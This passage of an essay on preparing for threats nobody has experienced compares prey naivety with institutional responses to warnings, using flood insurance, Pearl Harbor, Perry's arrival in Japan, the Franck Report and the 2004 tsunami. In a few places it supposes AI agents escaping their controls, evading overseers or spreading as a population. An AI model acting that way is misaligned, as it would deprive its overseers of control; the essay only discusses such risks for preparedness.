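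The dispute over whether apes and ravens have foresight matters less for the comparison with prey than its intensity suggests. Even on a generous reading, a raven prepares overnight for an apparatus it has already learned to open, which is much easier than preparing for a kind of predator it has never met. If Corballis is right that people differ from other animals only in degree, the argument from foresight can still hold, because it requires only that the difference be large.

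### What animals manage without foresight

Animals can also cope with a new predator by generalising from a familiar one, as the archetype hypothesis predicts and as the bandicoots that avoid dogs seem to do. In support, Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, cite experiments in which fish that had learned to fear one predator were more likely to fear its close relatives than its distant ones.

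Blumstein's multipredator hypothesis is that prey keep their responses even to an extinct predator as long as they still live with some other predator, because selection acts on antipredator behaviours as a package. Animals with no predators at all may lose their wariness quickly, because it takes time away from feeding. If something similar holds for institutions, those that regularly face attacks of any kind, such as banks, should be less naive toward AI agents than those that face none. This is only a conjecture, since an organisation's habits need not come as a package.

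Moseby and colleagues note that prey can also learn antipredator skills by watching trained companions, so not every individual has to survive an encounter with a predator first. This vicarious learning, a change in behaviour because of what happened to others, probably helps social species more than solitary ones. Direct exposure can also work quickly, as with the bettongs that became warier within 18 months of living alongside cats.

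Some animals die while the others learn. Moseby and colleagues report cases in which one or a few introduced predators devastated a threatened species. They also expect prey to recover a lost response to a native predator much more easily than to develop a new response to an introduced one. Yellowstone's elk, which recovered their old responses to wolves, are therefore a poor guide to how prey cope with a predator their ancestors never met.

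### Training prey before release

Conservationists have tried to teach captive-bred animals about predators without any of them being killed. Before releasing the animals, they expose them to signs of a predator together with something unpleasant. This is the closest the animals come to rehearsal, which is practising a response to an event that has not happened, but people choose the threat and plan the lesson. Predators are a serious problem for released animals, and foxes and cats account for about 80% of the failed attempts to introduce mammals in Australia.

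Moseby and colleagues found that training often changed how animals behaved, but that few studies had checked whether it helped them survive. They knew of cases where training helped captive-bred animals survive native predators, but none where it helped against introduced ones. They attributed this partly to unrealistic training, in which trainers used water pistols, rubber bands, loud noises or stuffed animals on wheels. Prey learned better from live predators than from models or scents, and houbara bustards, which are large ground-living birds, survived better after release if they had met live predators beforehand.

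Their alternative is to release small numbers of real predators among prey in fenced reserves or on islands. The predators would be sterilised and radio-collared, and managers would remove them if the prey population neared collapse. Neighbouring populations would be left untouched as insurance. Some prey would die, and the survivors would have learned from the predators or would carry the traits that had saved them. The aim is for the population to survive its first encounter with predators, even though some animals would not.

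Animals don't seem to learn much from model predators alone. In *Improving the success of reinforcement programs* (2023), Fleitz, Enstipp and colleagues confronted captive-bred European hamsters with a stuffed fox that an experimenter moved on a rod. Hamsters from the same breeding programme had earlier attacked a live ferret instead of hiding, which would probably be fatal in the wild. After the first confrontation, ten hamsters spent two weeks in a large outdoor enclosure and 12 stayed in their cages. Only the enclosure group behaved differently at the second confrontation, and most of the changes lasted for at least a month. The enclosure contained no predators, so the hamsters must have gained something more general than experience of foxes. Fleitz and colleagues did not measure survival, and they recaptured only ten of the original 15 enclosure hamsters in time for the test.

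The strongest recent evidence for training comes from *Survival benefits of antipredator training in captive-reared salmon* (Klemme, Hyvärinen and Karvonen, 2025), which reports two experiments with different results. In the first, the researchers twice exposed two-year-old salmon to the combined smells of pike and injured salmon, then put them in artificial streams with a pike for 22 hours. Training brought no clear benefit. Untrained fish already avoided the pike, and too few salmon died to show any difference in survival.

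In the second experiment, one-year-old salmon spent three ten-minute sessions with a live caged pike and freshly killed salmon. The researchers then released trained and untrained groups into separate streams with free-swimming pike for a week. Pike ate 161 of 472 salmon, and the trained fish had a 38% lower risk of death. Klemme and colleagues attribute the contrast with the first experiment mainly to differences in procedure, including the stronger cues, the extra session and the age of the fish. They found only four earlier studies of survival in natural or semi-natural conditions, and their results were evenly split. Two meta-analyses across many kinds of animal found that training improves survival, but they drew on a limited number of studies.

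Salmon avoid pike, a native predator, from birth, so the salmon result shows that training can sharpen an existing response, not that it can create a response to something new. Behaving well in a test also does not guarantee survival. The same limit applies to human rehearsal, including exercises for officials, because a team can perform well against a simulated threat that differs from the real one.

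### How new an imagined threat can be

People can imagine a threat without a trainer. In remarks published by the University of Queensland, Suddendorf says that people can imagine situations unlike anything they have experienced, although they often get the future "terribly wrong". In his account with Corballis, however, mental time travel arranges known elements in new ways. The two claims are compatible if the imagined situations are new only in their arrangement. Suddendorf's example in Scientific American is playing blindman's bluff on a busy street. People can see the danger without trying it because they already know about blindfolds and traffic.

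In that sense, human foresight is a wider form of generalising. The bandicoot extends its fear of dingoes to dogs, and the person extends what she knows about traffic to a game. Prey generalise mostly from what a predator looks, sounds or smells like, whereas people can also generalise from how something works. Suddendorf and Corballis write that general knowledge makes analogies and inferences possible. A planner can thus compare an AI agent with a dishonest employee before any agent has misbehaved, although the two look nothing alike.

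A composite image may still leave out anything that was not in its parts. Someone who imagines a rogue AI agent by combining a human hacker with a computer worm will think of theft and copying, but she may not think of a population of agents that dies out when it is small and spreads once it passes a certain size. Crawley and Tanaka reached that possibility through the algebra of their model. Algebra can reveal consequences that people would not have pictured, but the model's assumptions still came from a familiar field, ecology.

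The opposite difficulty is that people can imagine too much. Suddendorf and Corballis see no end to the scenarios a person might envisage. A child facing the forked tube can cover its two exits with two hands, but an agency facing a new technology does not know how many outcomes are possible and cannot prepare for all the ones it thinks of, so it has to decide which scenarios deserve money and attention. Past experience probably weighs heavily in that decision, so inexperience can limit which scenarios people choose even if it did not limit which ones they imagined. People can partly allow for this. Bulley calls the ability to reflect on the limits of one's own foresight "metaforesight", and notes that people make contingency plans because they know their first prediction may be wrong. A reserve of money or staff is useful against a threat that nobody imagined.

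### Language, writing and practice

Suddendorf thinks that foresight became so powerful in humans because people share it. He writes that the best way to learn about a holiday in New Zealand is to ask someone who has been there. Corballis (2018), in *Space, time, and language*, suggests that language evolved for sharing imagined scenarios. An animal generally has to be nearby to learn from a companion's fate, and if a whole population dies, no animal learns from it. People can learn from a disaster on another continent, even one that killed every witness, if investigators can work out what happened.

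People can preserve what they learn about a danger by writing it down. Quolls became less wary of dingoes and cats after 13 years without them, whereas a town can still learn from a written account of a flood after everyone who saw it has died. But the account preserves only the knowledge, and the town may still lose the habit of clearing its drains.

Deliberate practice can maintain a response or build one before it is needed. Suddendorf's group let children play with a ball on a string and a cup before they returned to a room where catching the ball would earn a reward. Children from about age four or five practised the skill they would need, but younger children did not. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, early humans kept making stone tools although plenty already lay on the ground, which Suddendorf thinks was probably for practice. Chimpanzees in Senegal thrust crude spears into tree hollows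 to kill bush babies, but no one has reported seeing them practise.

Early humans practising with spears already knew the animals they feared, and they would soon learn from a hunt or an attack whether their practice had helped. People preparing for a threat that nobody has met must first guess what to practise, and they may not learn whether their preparation helps until the threat arrives.

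## How far institutions act on warnings rather than on experience

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the management scholars Bazerman and Watkins write that after an institution receives a warning, its leaders must recognise the threat, give it priority over other business, and mobilise people and money against it. Failing at any one of these can leave the institution unprotected.

A predictable surprise is an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had the information they needed to anticipate it. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) lists the traits of such events. Leaders know that the problem exists and will not solve itself, and people in the organisation can see it getting worse. Fixing it costs money now for an uncertain benefit later. People are also attached to the status quo, and a minority that profits from it resists change.

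In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, Bazerman uses the three steps to identify where particular governments failed. He judges that the Clinton administration recognised the terrorist threat to American airliners but did not give it priority, even though a commission under Vice President Al Gore had described the weaknesses in airport security. The Bush administration, he thinks, later failed even to recognise the threat. On climate change, he blames short-term priorities and industry lobbying, because he considers the scientific consensus too strong for recognition to be the main obstacle.

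Bazerman also requires that there be little doubt that a large disaster is coming, even if nobody knows its details. Loss of control over AI does not clearly meet that condition, because experts disagree about whether it will happen at all. The three steps are still useful for AI, but recognition is harder than in his examples.

The steps correspond only partly to the levels of prey naivety.

| Step | What failure looks like | Level of naivety |
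|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Nobody in charge sees the threat | Level 1 |
| Give priority | Leaders know of the threat and attend to other things | Level 2 if inexperience is the reason; otherwise unprepared but not naive |
| Mobilise | The institution takes unsuitable measures | Level 2, with the same condition |
| Mobilise | The measures suit the threat but are too weak or too late | Level 3 |

Priority is the awkward case, and it is where the town that believed its flood map and built nothing went wrong.

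### Signals, noise and repeated alarms

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the best-known study of failed recognition, examines the Japanese attack of December 1941. American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. But according to Wohlstetter, the signals that pointed to an attack were scattered and hard to pick out from a mass of irrelevant information, or noise. Bureaucracy delayed some signals, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them.

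In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the economist Thomas Schelling blames a "poverty of expectations", a preoccupation with a few familiar dangers. If he is right, inexperience can keep an organisation from recognising a threat even when it already holds the evidence. This is close to level 1 naivety, and it counts against the idea that an organisation with all the information must have been able to see what was coming. Some surprises look predictable only in hindsight, because investigators know which signals mattered and officials did not know this before the attack.

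Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, are more hopeful. They revisited Pearl Harbor with a Bayesian model, which updates the probability of an attack as evidence arrives. They argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information that the Americans misread. The probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low, but the consequences were serious enough that the calculation might have helped the people in charge.

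In an invented example, the chance of an attack is 2%, and a fleet is three times as likely to go silent before an attack as at other times. Silence then raises the odds of an attack from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 6%. If an alert costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 40, the silence raises its expected saving from 0.8 to 2.3. The alert is now worth its cost, although an attack is still unlikely.

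But about 94 of every 100 such alerts would be false alarms, and officials who have seen dozens of false alarms may ignore the next alert. American officials received many warnings of terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the repetition seems to have dulled their response. The political scientist Richard Betts places much of the blame for such failures on the people who receive intelligence. He argues that if a government declines to pay for costly defences despite ample but imperfect warning, that is at least as much a failure of policy as of intelligence.

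Betts doubts that reform can end these failures, partly because policymakers want incompatible things. According to the CIA's review of his 2007 book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, they ask, for example, for several independent opinions and also a single agreed line, and for analysis that is both honest about complex realities and unambiguous.

Reformers can also overcorrect. FAS's *In Print* (2007), a notice of the same book by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that after the Aldrich Ames espionage case, overseers wanted to restrict who saw information about clandestine operations. A decade later, after the September 2001 attacks, the main recommendation was to share information more widely. Each reform responded to the most recent failure and probably made the other kind somewhat more likely, so learning from experience can leave an institution less prepared for a different threat.

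### Why known threats wait

Schelling's idea of surprise covers more than missed signals. It also includes procrastination, decisions delayed by internal disagreement, dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and people's inability to act until they are sure the moment has come, "which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Bazerman finds the first of these in the American government before September 2001. The FBI, the CIA, the aviation regulator and others each had some of the relevant information, but nobody had the specific job of preventing such an attack. Leaders are also rarely rewarded for averting a disaster the public never knew was possible. Groups that would lose from prevention can delay it by calling for more study or by funding sympathetic politicians.

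The harm done by acting is also easier to notice than the harm done by doing nothing. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Ritov and Baron asked people whether they would vaccinate children against a disease expected to kill 10 in 10,000, when the vaccine would kill a smaller number. Many would not accept a single death from the vaccine, even if refusing vaccination meant five additional deaths. Officials who think the same way would reject a safeguard that did some harm, even if going without it did more.

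Insurance Thought Leadership's *6 Reasons We Aren't Prepared for Disasters*, adapted from Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther's *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), lists six biases that fit the three steps of recognition, prioritization and response fairly well. Optimism (underestimating the chance of a loss) and simplification (attending to only some of the relevant factors) mainly interfere with recognition. Myopia (a short time horizon) and amnesia (forgetting past disasters too quickly) lower the priority of a known threat. Inertia (keeping to the status quo when the benefits of change are uncertain) and herding (copying others) mostly delay the response. When Hurricane Ike hit Texas in 2008 after a week of warnings, only 39% of the homeowners who suffered flood losses had flood insurance.

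Only amnesia, of the six biases, is directly about experience. An agency that has dealt with a threat for decades can still be myopic about it or copy its neighbours, and will then be unprepared without being naive. Herding is another reason to doubt that several institutions would succeed or fail independently.

Irons quotes Bazerman and Watkins, who write that people do not want to invest in preventing "a problem that we have not experienced and cannot imagine ...". Taken literally, this allows that a threat imagined in enough detail might move people as much as one they have lived through. But people easily overrate how much detail helps. *Why We Under-Prepare for Hazards* reports that planners in New Orleans had simulated a hurricane that put 87% of the city under water before Katrina did much the same. The region's evacuation for a real hurricane the year before had also exposed many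 of the weaknesses that Katrina exposed again.

### What floods do to insurance

Flood insurance allows a better test of whether experience matters, because floods strike American communities in different years and researchers can count the policies. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) uses yearly policy counts for each community to compare the number of policies per person before and after 643 large floods over 18 years, all presidentially declared disasters. Its key assumption is that, given a community's geography and general trends over time, the year a flood struck was random.

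Price could not explain a change, since the federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for homes that have flooded. New information about risk from a new flood could not explain much either, because most communities already had decades of flood records and residents could look up their own property on a detailed map.

Homeowners bought more flood insurance after their community flooded. The effect on take-up peaked at 9% and then steadily declined, and after nine years Gallagher could not distinguish it from zero. Take-up rose and fell in the same way when a community flooded again. Homeowners who fully used the 50-year flood record would not behave like this. Gallagher thinks residents may forget past floods, or newcomers may count only the floods since they arrived. Take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that migration is part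 of the explanation.

Flood insurance take-up also rose in communities that had not flooded but received the same local television as places that had. The rise was about one third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. Television stations carried three times as many flood stories when there was a major flood in their area. Among communities in the same television market, distance from the flood made no difference.

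Homeowners who respond to television news of floods in other communities are learning vicariously, which animals rarely do on such a scale. But this learning was much weaker than learning from direct experience. Homeowners responded just as much when the flooded community had a different flood history from their own, which suggests that they were reacting more to the news than to any inference about their own risk. Television stations would have no such stories to carry about a threat that has not yet harmed anyone.

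Part of the rise in the flooded communities may not come from learning. In a 2017 study cited in Petkov and Ortega's *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024), Carolyn Kousky attributed most of the temporary increase after storms to a rule of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). People who accept its disaster aid must hold flood insurance for at least three years. The rule is less likely to explain the rise in communities that only saw the flood on television. In *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (2023), Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke concentrated on places where flood insurance is voluntary and still found a 7% rise in the year after a flood disaster. The rise had disappeared after five years, and it was substantially larger if the area had also flooded the year before.

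Petkov and Ortega used flood data for individual buildings and insurance records for each census tract to compare New York City's official flood zone with the area around it before and after Hurricane Sandy, which struck in October 2012. Insurance rose in both areas after the storm. Inside the zone, the increase disappeared after three years, when FEMA's insurance requirement lapsed. Just outside the zone, where residents had no general duty to insure and policies were cheap, it lasted a decade or more. Petkov and Ortega conclude that people outside the zone, some of whom may never have been flooded before, raised their estimate of the risk and kept it raised.

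This is the best evidence here that the lesson of a disaster can last. But the people who learned it had been through a flood, so it supports the view that experience drives preparation. Residents' behaviour before Sandy is better evidence for foresight. Just outside the flood zone, within 250 metres of it, there were already about 26 flood insurance policies per 100 houses, most of them presumably voluntary. Inside the zone the figure was about 78, though the law required many homeowners with mortgages there to have insurance. Flooding later reached about 30% of the buildings in the outer band, so many owners had judged the danger correctly, but more had not.

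All of these studies concern households buying insurance. A government, unlike a household, can employ people whose whole job is to remember, but it also depends on voters, who might not want it to prepare.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters give presidents any reason to prepare for disasters. They compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, controlling for fixed differences between counties and national changes between elections. Relief spending consisted mostly of direct payments after disasters, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending, counted over the three years before each election, included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

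Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness reduces damage by more than $7 within a single election cycle and by about $15 in total. A president who wants votes therefore has little reason to spend on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, report that federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

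Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than preparation, without testing which is right. Relief goes to individuals, while everybody shares a levee. The media cover rescues more than drainage. A project's benefits may arrive only after the president who funded it has left office, and voters may care little about benefits that are years away. Voters also cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. All of these reasons would apply to preparation against AI agents, especially the last, because a safeguard that worked perfectly would leave no visible evidence of the harm it prevented.

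To test whether voters really oppose preparedness, Bechtel and Mannino surveyed 2,618 Americans online and asked each to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who had lived through a disaster did not give systematically more to preparedness, and this held for both self-reported experience and disaster records for where they lived. People who thought a future disaster was likely were not significantly more willing to support preparedness either, but more patient people were.

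This is a problem for the view that institutions learn only from harm, since here voters learned nothing from harm about which policy to prefer. People in the insurance studies did respond to floods, but buying insurance is different from wanting the government to build a levee. A flood may convince someone of the danger and convince them even more of the need for relief.

The result on patience also connects with Bulley's finding that imagining future events made people more patient. If patient people prefer to prepare, foresight might indirectly raise support for preparedness. Neither study tested both steps, and a brief laboratory exercise may not have the same effect as a patient temperament.

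Bechtel and Mannino then gave randomly chosen groups different information. One question described a dam that would cut flood damage by about $20 million and cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support fell as the cost rose, and it also shifted with information about how effective such investment was. The effects were similar for supporters of different parties and for people with and without experience of disasters. So clear information about a policy could change support among people whose views a flood had not changed. But survey respondents did not have to pay for the dam they supported, and in a real election nobody shows each voter a dam's cost and benefit side by side.

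Legislators may also be misjudging what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators respond to what they believe voters want, but are still more willing to spend on relief. The brief also reports that learning what past disasters cost their state could lead voters to support preparedness, even without estimates of future damage.

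These surveys and the election results are compatible. Voters may approve of preparation when asked about it and still fail to notice it when they vote. A legislator who funded preparedness would then lose few votes and gain few, so officials who already want to prepare could do so without much political risk. But the decision would depend on their own motivation, and an institution under pressure from other problems will often put preparation off.

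Institutions find it even harder to act on a threat that has not yet caused any losses. Legislators can tell voters what hurricanes have cost their state, but for loss of control over AI they would have to rely on projections, which are easier to dispute.

### Threats with no victims yet

Two theories of how governments take up problems have different implications for such a threat. The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the first in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem and gives people who already wanted change an opportunity to get it. Earthquakes produced more debate about prevention than hurricanes did, because an organised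 community of scientists and engineers was pressing for action on earthquakes and hurricanes had no equivalent.

In *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), Rob DeLeo examines American debates over nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming, and argues that governments sometimes make policy for problems that still lie ahead. Without a disaster to attract attention, indicators that a problem is growing, such as measurements, case counts and projections, matter more.

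Under Birkland's theory, a threat with no victims should mostly remain the concern of specialists. They can write reports and draft laws, but few politicians will spend much on the problem until something happens. Birkland's definition of such an event includes those that only reveal a greater danger, so a near miss could be enough if it were public and dramatic. On DeLeo's account, officials could act earlier if they had indicators they trusted. For AI agents, these might be test results showing that models can carry out longer attacks or evade their overseers more often.

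Nanotechnology is the best precedent among DeLeo's cases because it alone comes close to a threat without victims. Planners for pandemic influenza could look back on 1918, and global warming was already under way. The American government responded to nanotechnology largely by funding research. This one case suggests, but cannot show, that governments find it easier to study a new danger in advance than to restrict the people who might cause it. Indicators may be enough for the first two of the three steps, recognition and some priority, while costly mobilisation still happens only after an event.

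The insurance studies fit Birkland's theory better, since households had flood maps all along but bought insurance mainly after floods. Bechtel and Mannino's experiments fit DeLeo's better, because information changed people's views and past harm did not. The two theories differ most for a threat whose first harm is irreversible. If Birkland is right, a government would learn in time only if a smaller event came first, such as an AI agent escaping its controls and doing limited damage. Officials might then prepare for a repeat of that incident, much as the intelligence reformers did after Ames, and be unprepared for an agent that did something else.

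## Warnings that were not acted on

Officials in Japan, the United States and Thailand received specific warnings of four dangers, one to eleven years before the harm occurred. For each case, this section covers who gave the warning and when, how new the threat was to the institution, which step failed (recognition, prioritisation or mobilisation), and what partial measures people took. All four cases ended badly, so they can show where preparation fails but not how often.

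| Place | Warning | What came | How new it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Dutch reports and letters, 1842 to 1852 | American warships off Edo, July 1853 | Foreign ships were familiar; a modern fleet that could threaten the capital was not |
| United States | The Franck Report, June 1945 | A Soviet atomic bomb, August 1949 | New in kind |
| Thailand | Smith Dharmasaroja, 1998 | The tsunami of December 2004 | New to everyone in office |
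| New Orleans | The Hurricane Pam exercise, July 2004 | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | Rare but familiar |

### Japan and the American warships

The Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan from Edo, now Tokyo, through an administration known as the bakufu. They allowed only one European nation, the Dutch, to trade, and confined its merchants to Deshima, a small island in Nagasaki harbour. In return, the bakufu expected the Dutch to supply foreign news. Matsukata, in *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism*, dates this duty to 1641, when the Japanese feared an attack by Portugal or Spain. Two centuries later they were more worried about Britain.

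On 20 July 1842 Pieter Bik, the new head of the Dutch post, reported that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japan's ports once it had finished the Opium War against China. An 1825 order then required the Japanese to drive foreign ships away by force. Less than six weeks after Bik's report, the bakufu replaced the 1825 order with one to give such ships basic supplies, including firewood and water. Matsukata (2011), in *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun*, finds the internal decision hard to trace but thinks Bik's news was probably the immediate cause. This was fast vicarious learning from a war in another country.

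The new order cost almost nothing, whereas forts and ships were expensive. The bakufu also surveyed the coast after the Opium War to improve its defenses, but it abandoned most of its plans for fortifications after a change of leadership in 1843, according to Cortazzi's (2008) review of the historian Mitani Hiroshi's book *Escape from Impasse*.

In August 1844 a Dutch warship brought the shogun a letter from King Willem II. The king described the Opium War and warned that Japan might suffer the same fate: "Soften your laws against foreigners, or fortunate Japan may be destroyed by war." He claimed to have no political interest, but Matsukata shows from Dutch archives that he did. The Dutch wanted to know whether the 1842 order meant that Japan was about to open to their rivals, and they feared having to choose sides if Britain attacked.

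In a letter whose authenticity is hard to confirm, the Nagasaki magistrate, Izawa Masayoshi, wrote that Britain and France wanted trade, not territory, and that a violent response would have unimaginable results. He had understood the Dutch king's warning, but he also called the Dutch "sly", because the heads of their trading post had long cited foreign threats to argue for better terms of trade. In July 1845 the shogun's senior councillors replied that Japan's ancestral laws did not permit diplomatic relations with the Netherlands, and that they would return any further letters unopened. Officials had given Russian envoys much the same answer decades earlier.

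The king's letter may still have done some good. When the bakufu later discussed going back to expelling ships by force, dissenters prevented it, and Matsukata thinks the letter had helped show them the danger.

The Dutch then weakened their own warnings. In October 1850 the outgoing and incoming heads of the Deshima post told their governor-general that the Japanese were increasingly anxious and took the Dutch news reports very seriously. They advised him to include in the reports whatever he knew of British and American plans. In June 1851 he and his council decided to keep an American plan secret, so as not to cause the Japanese "unnecessary anxiety". In 1852 the Dutch changed course, and the governor-general sent a letter and a draft treaty to Nagasaki. The magistrate accepted the letter once the Dutch had assured him that it needed no reply. That November the bakufu told the Dutch that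 it considered the matter closed.

An article in Japan Today claims that the bakufu did not take the report about the Americans seriously, partly because British ships had not come after a similar Dutch report fourteen years earlier. This fits Izawa's distrust, but it fits poorly with how urgently officials had requested and translated Dutch news two years before. They may have believed that foreign ships would come and doubted only the timing the Dutch reported.

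### The state of Japan's defences in 1853

Work on the defences had continued. *Naval Technology and the Geopolitics of the Kuroshio Highway* (Rüegg, 2025) describes systematic improvements around Edo from 1845, when Abe Masahiro became the bakufu's chief councillor. Foreign ships had approached Edo four times since 1837. In 1846 the American officer James Biddle entered Edo Bay with two ships that carried over a hundred cannons between them. In 1849 Abe authorised the magistrate at Uraga, at the mouth of the bay, to negotiate with foreign ships so that they would leave sooner.

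Abe's officials concentrated on shore batteries, partly to save money. One adviser, Shibukawa Rokuzō, argued that foreigners improved their weapons every year, so copying them was a waste. Another official, Egawa Tarōzaemon, warned that an enemy could "strangle" Edo by cutting the sea routes that supplied it, which about 7,500 vessels used each year. The British had done something similar to China in 1842 by blocking the canal that carried grain north to Beijing. Egawa wanted gunboats, but opponents worried that people would mistake large Japanese gunboats for invaders and panic. The bakufu also relied on regional lords for much of its coastal defence, and officials feared exhausting their finances.

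Commodore Matthew Perry arrived at Uraga with four American warships on 8 July 1853. He brought a letter from his president asking for trade, coal and good treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and he said he might return in the spring with a much larger force. The bakufu had too little notice of his approach to build a navy, though accounts differ on how much it had. Rüegg gives over a month, but according to the Japan Today article, Abe received a full report only on 5 July.

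The collection *Meiji Japan Through Contemporary Sources* includes what two powerful lords told the bakufu that year. Tokugawa Nariaki, who wanted to expel the Americans, recalled that the government had put off expulsion in 1842, apparently to gain time for arming, yet he wrote that "the arms of the lords do not seem to be particularly well furnished". Ii Naosuke, who favoured limited trade, wrote that Japan had had no warships with cannon capable of opposing an invasion since 1609, and that building a ship able to sail abroad would take one or two years. Nariaki had a reason to exaggerate, since he hoped to shame the government into action, but Ii described the same weakness while favouring the opposite policy.

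The government could move quickly once the ships had come. That autumn Egawa began building eleven artificial islands for gun batteries in Edo Bay, and his workers finished five within a year. The bakufu also asked the Dutch for seven warships, although Japan had no crews trained to use them. Perry returned in 1854, and the two countries signed a convention without fighting. Cortazzi quotes Mitani's view that the national humiliation of this forced opening was a fundamental factor in the collapse of the shoguns' authority.

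Japan's leaders recognised the threat at least eleven years before Perry's fleet arrived. They gave it priority only intermittently, and the defences they mobilised were too weak and left the sea routes open, which resembles level 3 naivety. Inexperience explains only part of this. The bakufu had dealt with Russian raids and foreign surveys for decades, but it had never faced a fleet like Perry's. Its insistence on precedent in 1845 looks like level 2 naivety, because it applied an old response to a changed threat. Abandoned budgets and disagreement over whether to strengthen defences or avoid conflict would have hampered an experienced government too.

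### The Franck Report

In a report dated 11 June 1945, before anyone had exploded a nuclear weapon, seven scientists warned the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, about a nuclear arms race. They worked at the University of Chicago's laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. They predicted that the race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten years to draw level.

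Franck's group reasoned from how the weapon worked. Scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts of nuclear fission, and the United States could not control all the world's uranium, so secrecy would preserve the American lead for only a few years. The group did not expect scientists to find an adequate defence. Because American industry was crowded into large cities, the United States would be especially vulnerable, and an arms race would be a bad prospect for it even if it stayed ahead.

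The 1945 Franck Report concluded that only international control could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to negotiate that control. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the government thought an agreement unlikely, the report advised against any early use of the bomb, since waiting would postpone the race.

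Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June with Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work. They could not see Stimson and left the report with an aide. Compton added a note objecting that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save by ending the war. Stimson's advisers on the bomb, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. On 16 June a panel of four scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

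It is unclear whether Stimson read the report, but he already recognised the threat. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime science, had told him in September 1944 that the American lead would be short. In April 1945 he had told President Truman that the United States could not expect to remain the only country with the bomb. If the government failed, its failure was one of priority. It put ending the war first, a choice many would defend.

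Some officials also misjudged the speed of the race. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Franck's group had thought that timing possible, a better forecast than the CIA's, though its scientists had no access to intelligence on the Soviet programme.

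The American government did make one large attempt at prevention in June 1946, when its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused inspections on those terms. By then prevention depended on Soviet consent as well as American money and effort.

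Franck's recommendation might not have worked. The Soviet Union had started its own bomb programme during the war and had spies inside the Manhattan Project, so Stalin already knew much of what a demonstration would have revealed. The case is strong evidence that people can foresee an unprecedented danger, but much weaker evidence that acting on this warning would have prevented it.

### Smith Dharmasaroja and the Andaman coast

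In 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, then head of the Thai Meteorological Department, warned that a tsunami could strike Thailand's south-western coast, which includes the resort island of Phuket. He wanted beachfront hotels to have alarms. Local officials and businesses feared for the tourist trade, and some accused him of scaring visitors away. According to press reports after the 2004 tsunami, some provinces made it clear that he was not welcome. The authorities built no warning system.

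On 26 December 2004 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off Sumatra. The waves took roughly two hours to reach Phuket, long enough for people to walk to higher ground. Thailand's Meteorological Department detected the earthquake but issued no tsunami warning before the waves arrived. It had no instruments at sea that could confirm a tsunami, and the Indian Ocean, unlike the Pacific, had no international warning system. Thai newspapers reported that officials had also worried that a false alarm would damage tourism. More than 5,000 people died in Thailand, and nearly 3,000 more were missing.

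Officials had little in their own experience to make the danger seem real. No comparable tsunami had hit the coast in living memory, and no institution there had faced one. In 2008 Kruawun Jankaew and colleagues published a study that used sand layers on Phra Thong, an island north of Phuket, to date the last tsunami of similar size to about 550 to 700 years earlier.

The Moken, a seafaring people who live on the Surin Islands off the same coast, had stories about a great wave that follows when the sea suddenly draws back. When the water withdrew that morning, they ran uphill, and almost all of them survived. Elsewhere, tourists walked out onto the exposed seabed to look. Tilly Smith, a ten-year-old English girl on a beach in Phuket, had studied tsunamis at school two weeks earlier. She recognised the signs and persuaded her parents, and then hotel staff, to clear the beach.

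The Moken had learned of the danger from stories and the girl from a lesson, and neither had lived through a tsunami. This is good evidence that vicarious learning can replace direct experience, but the knowledge has to reach people who can act on it. Smith Dharmasaroja had the knowledge and ran the right department, but the department did not maintain it as a working routine after he left.

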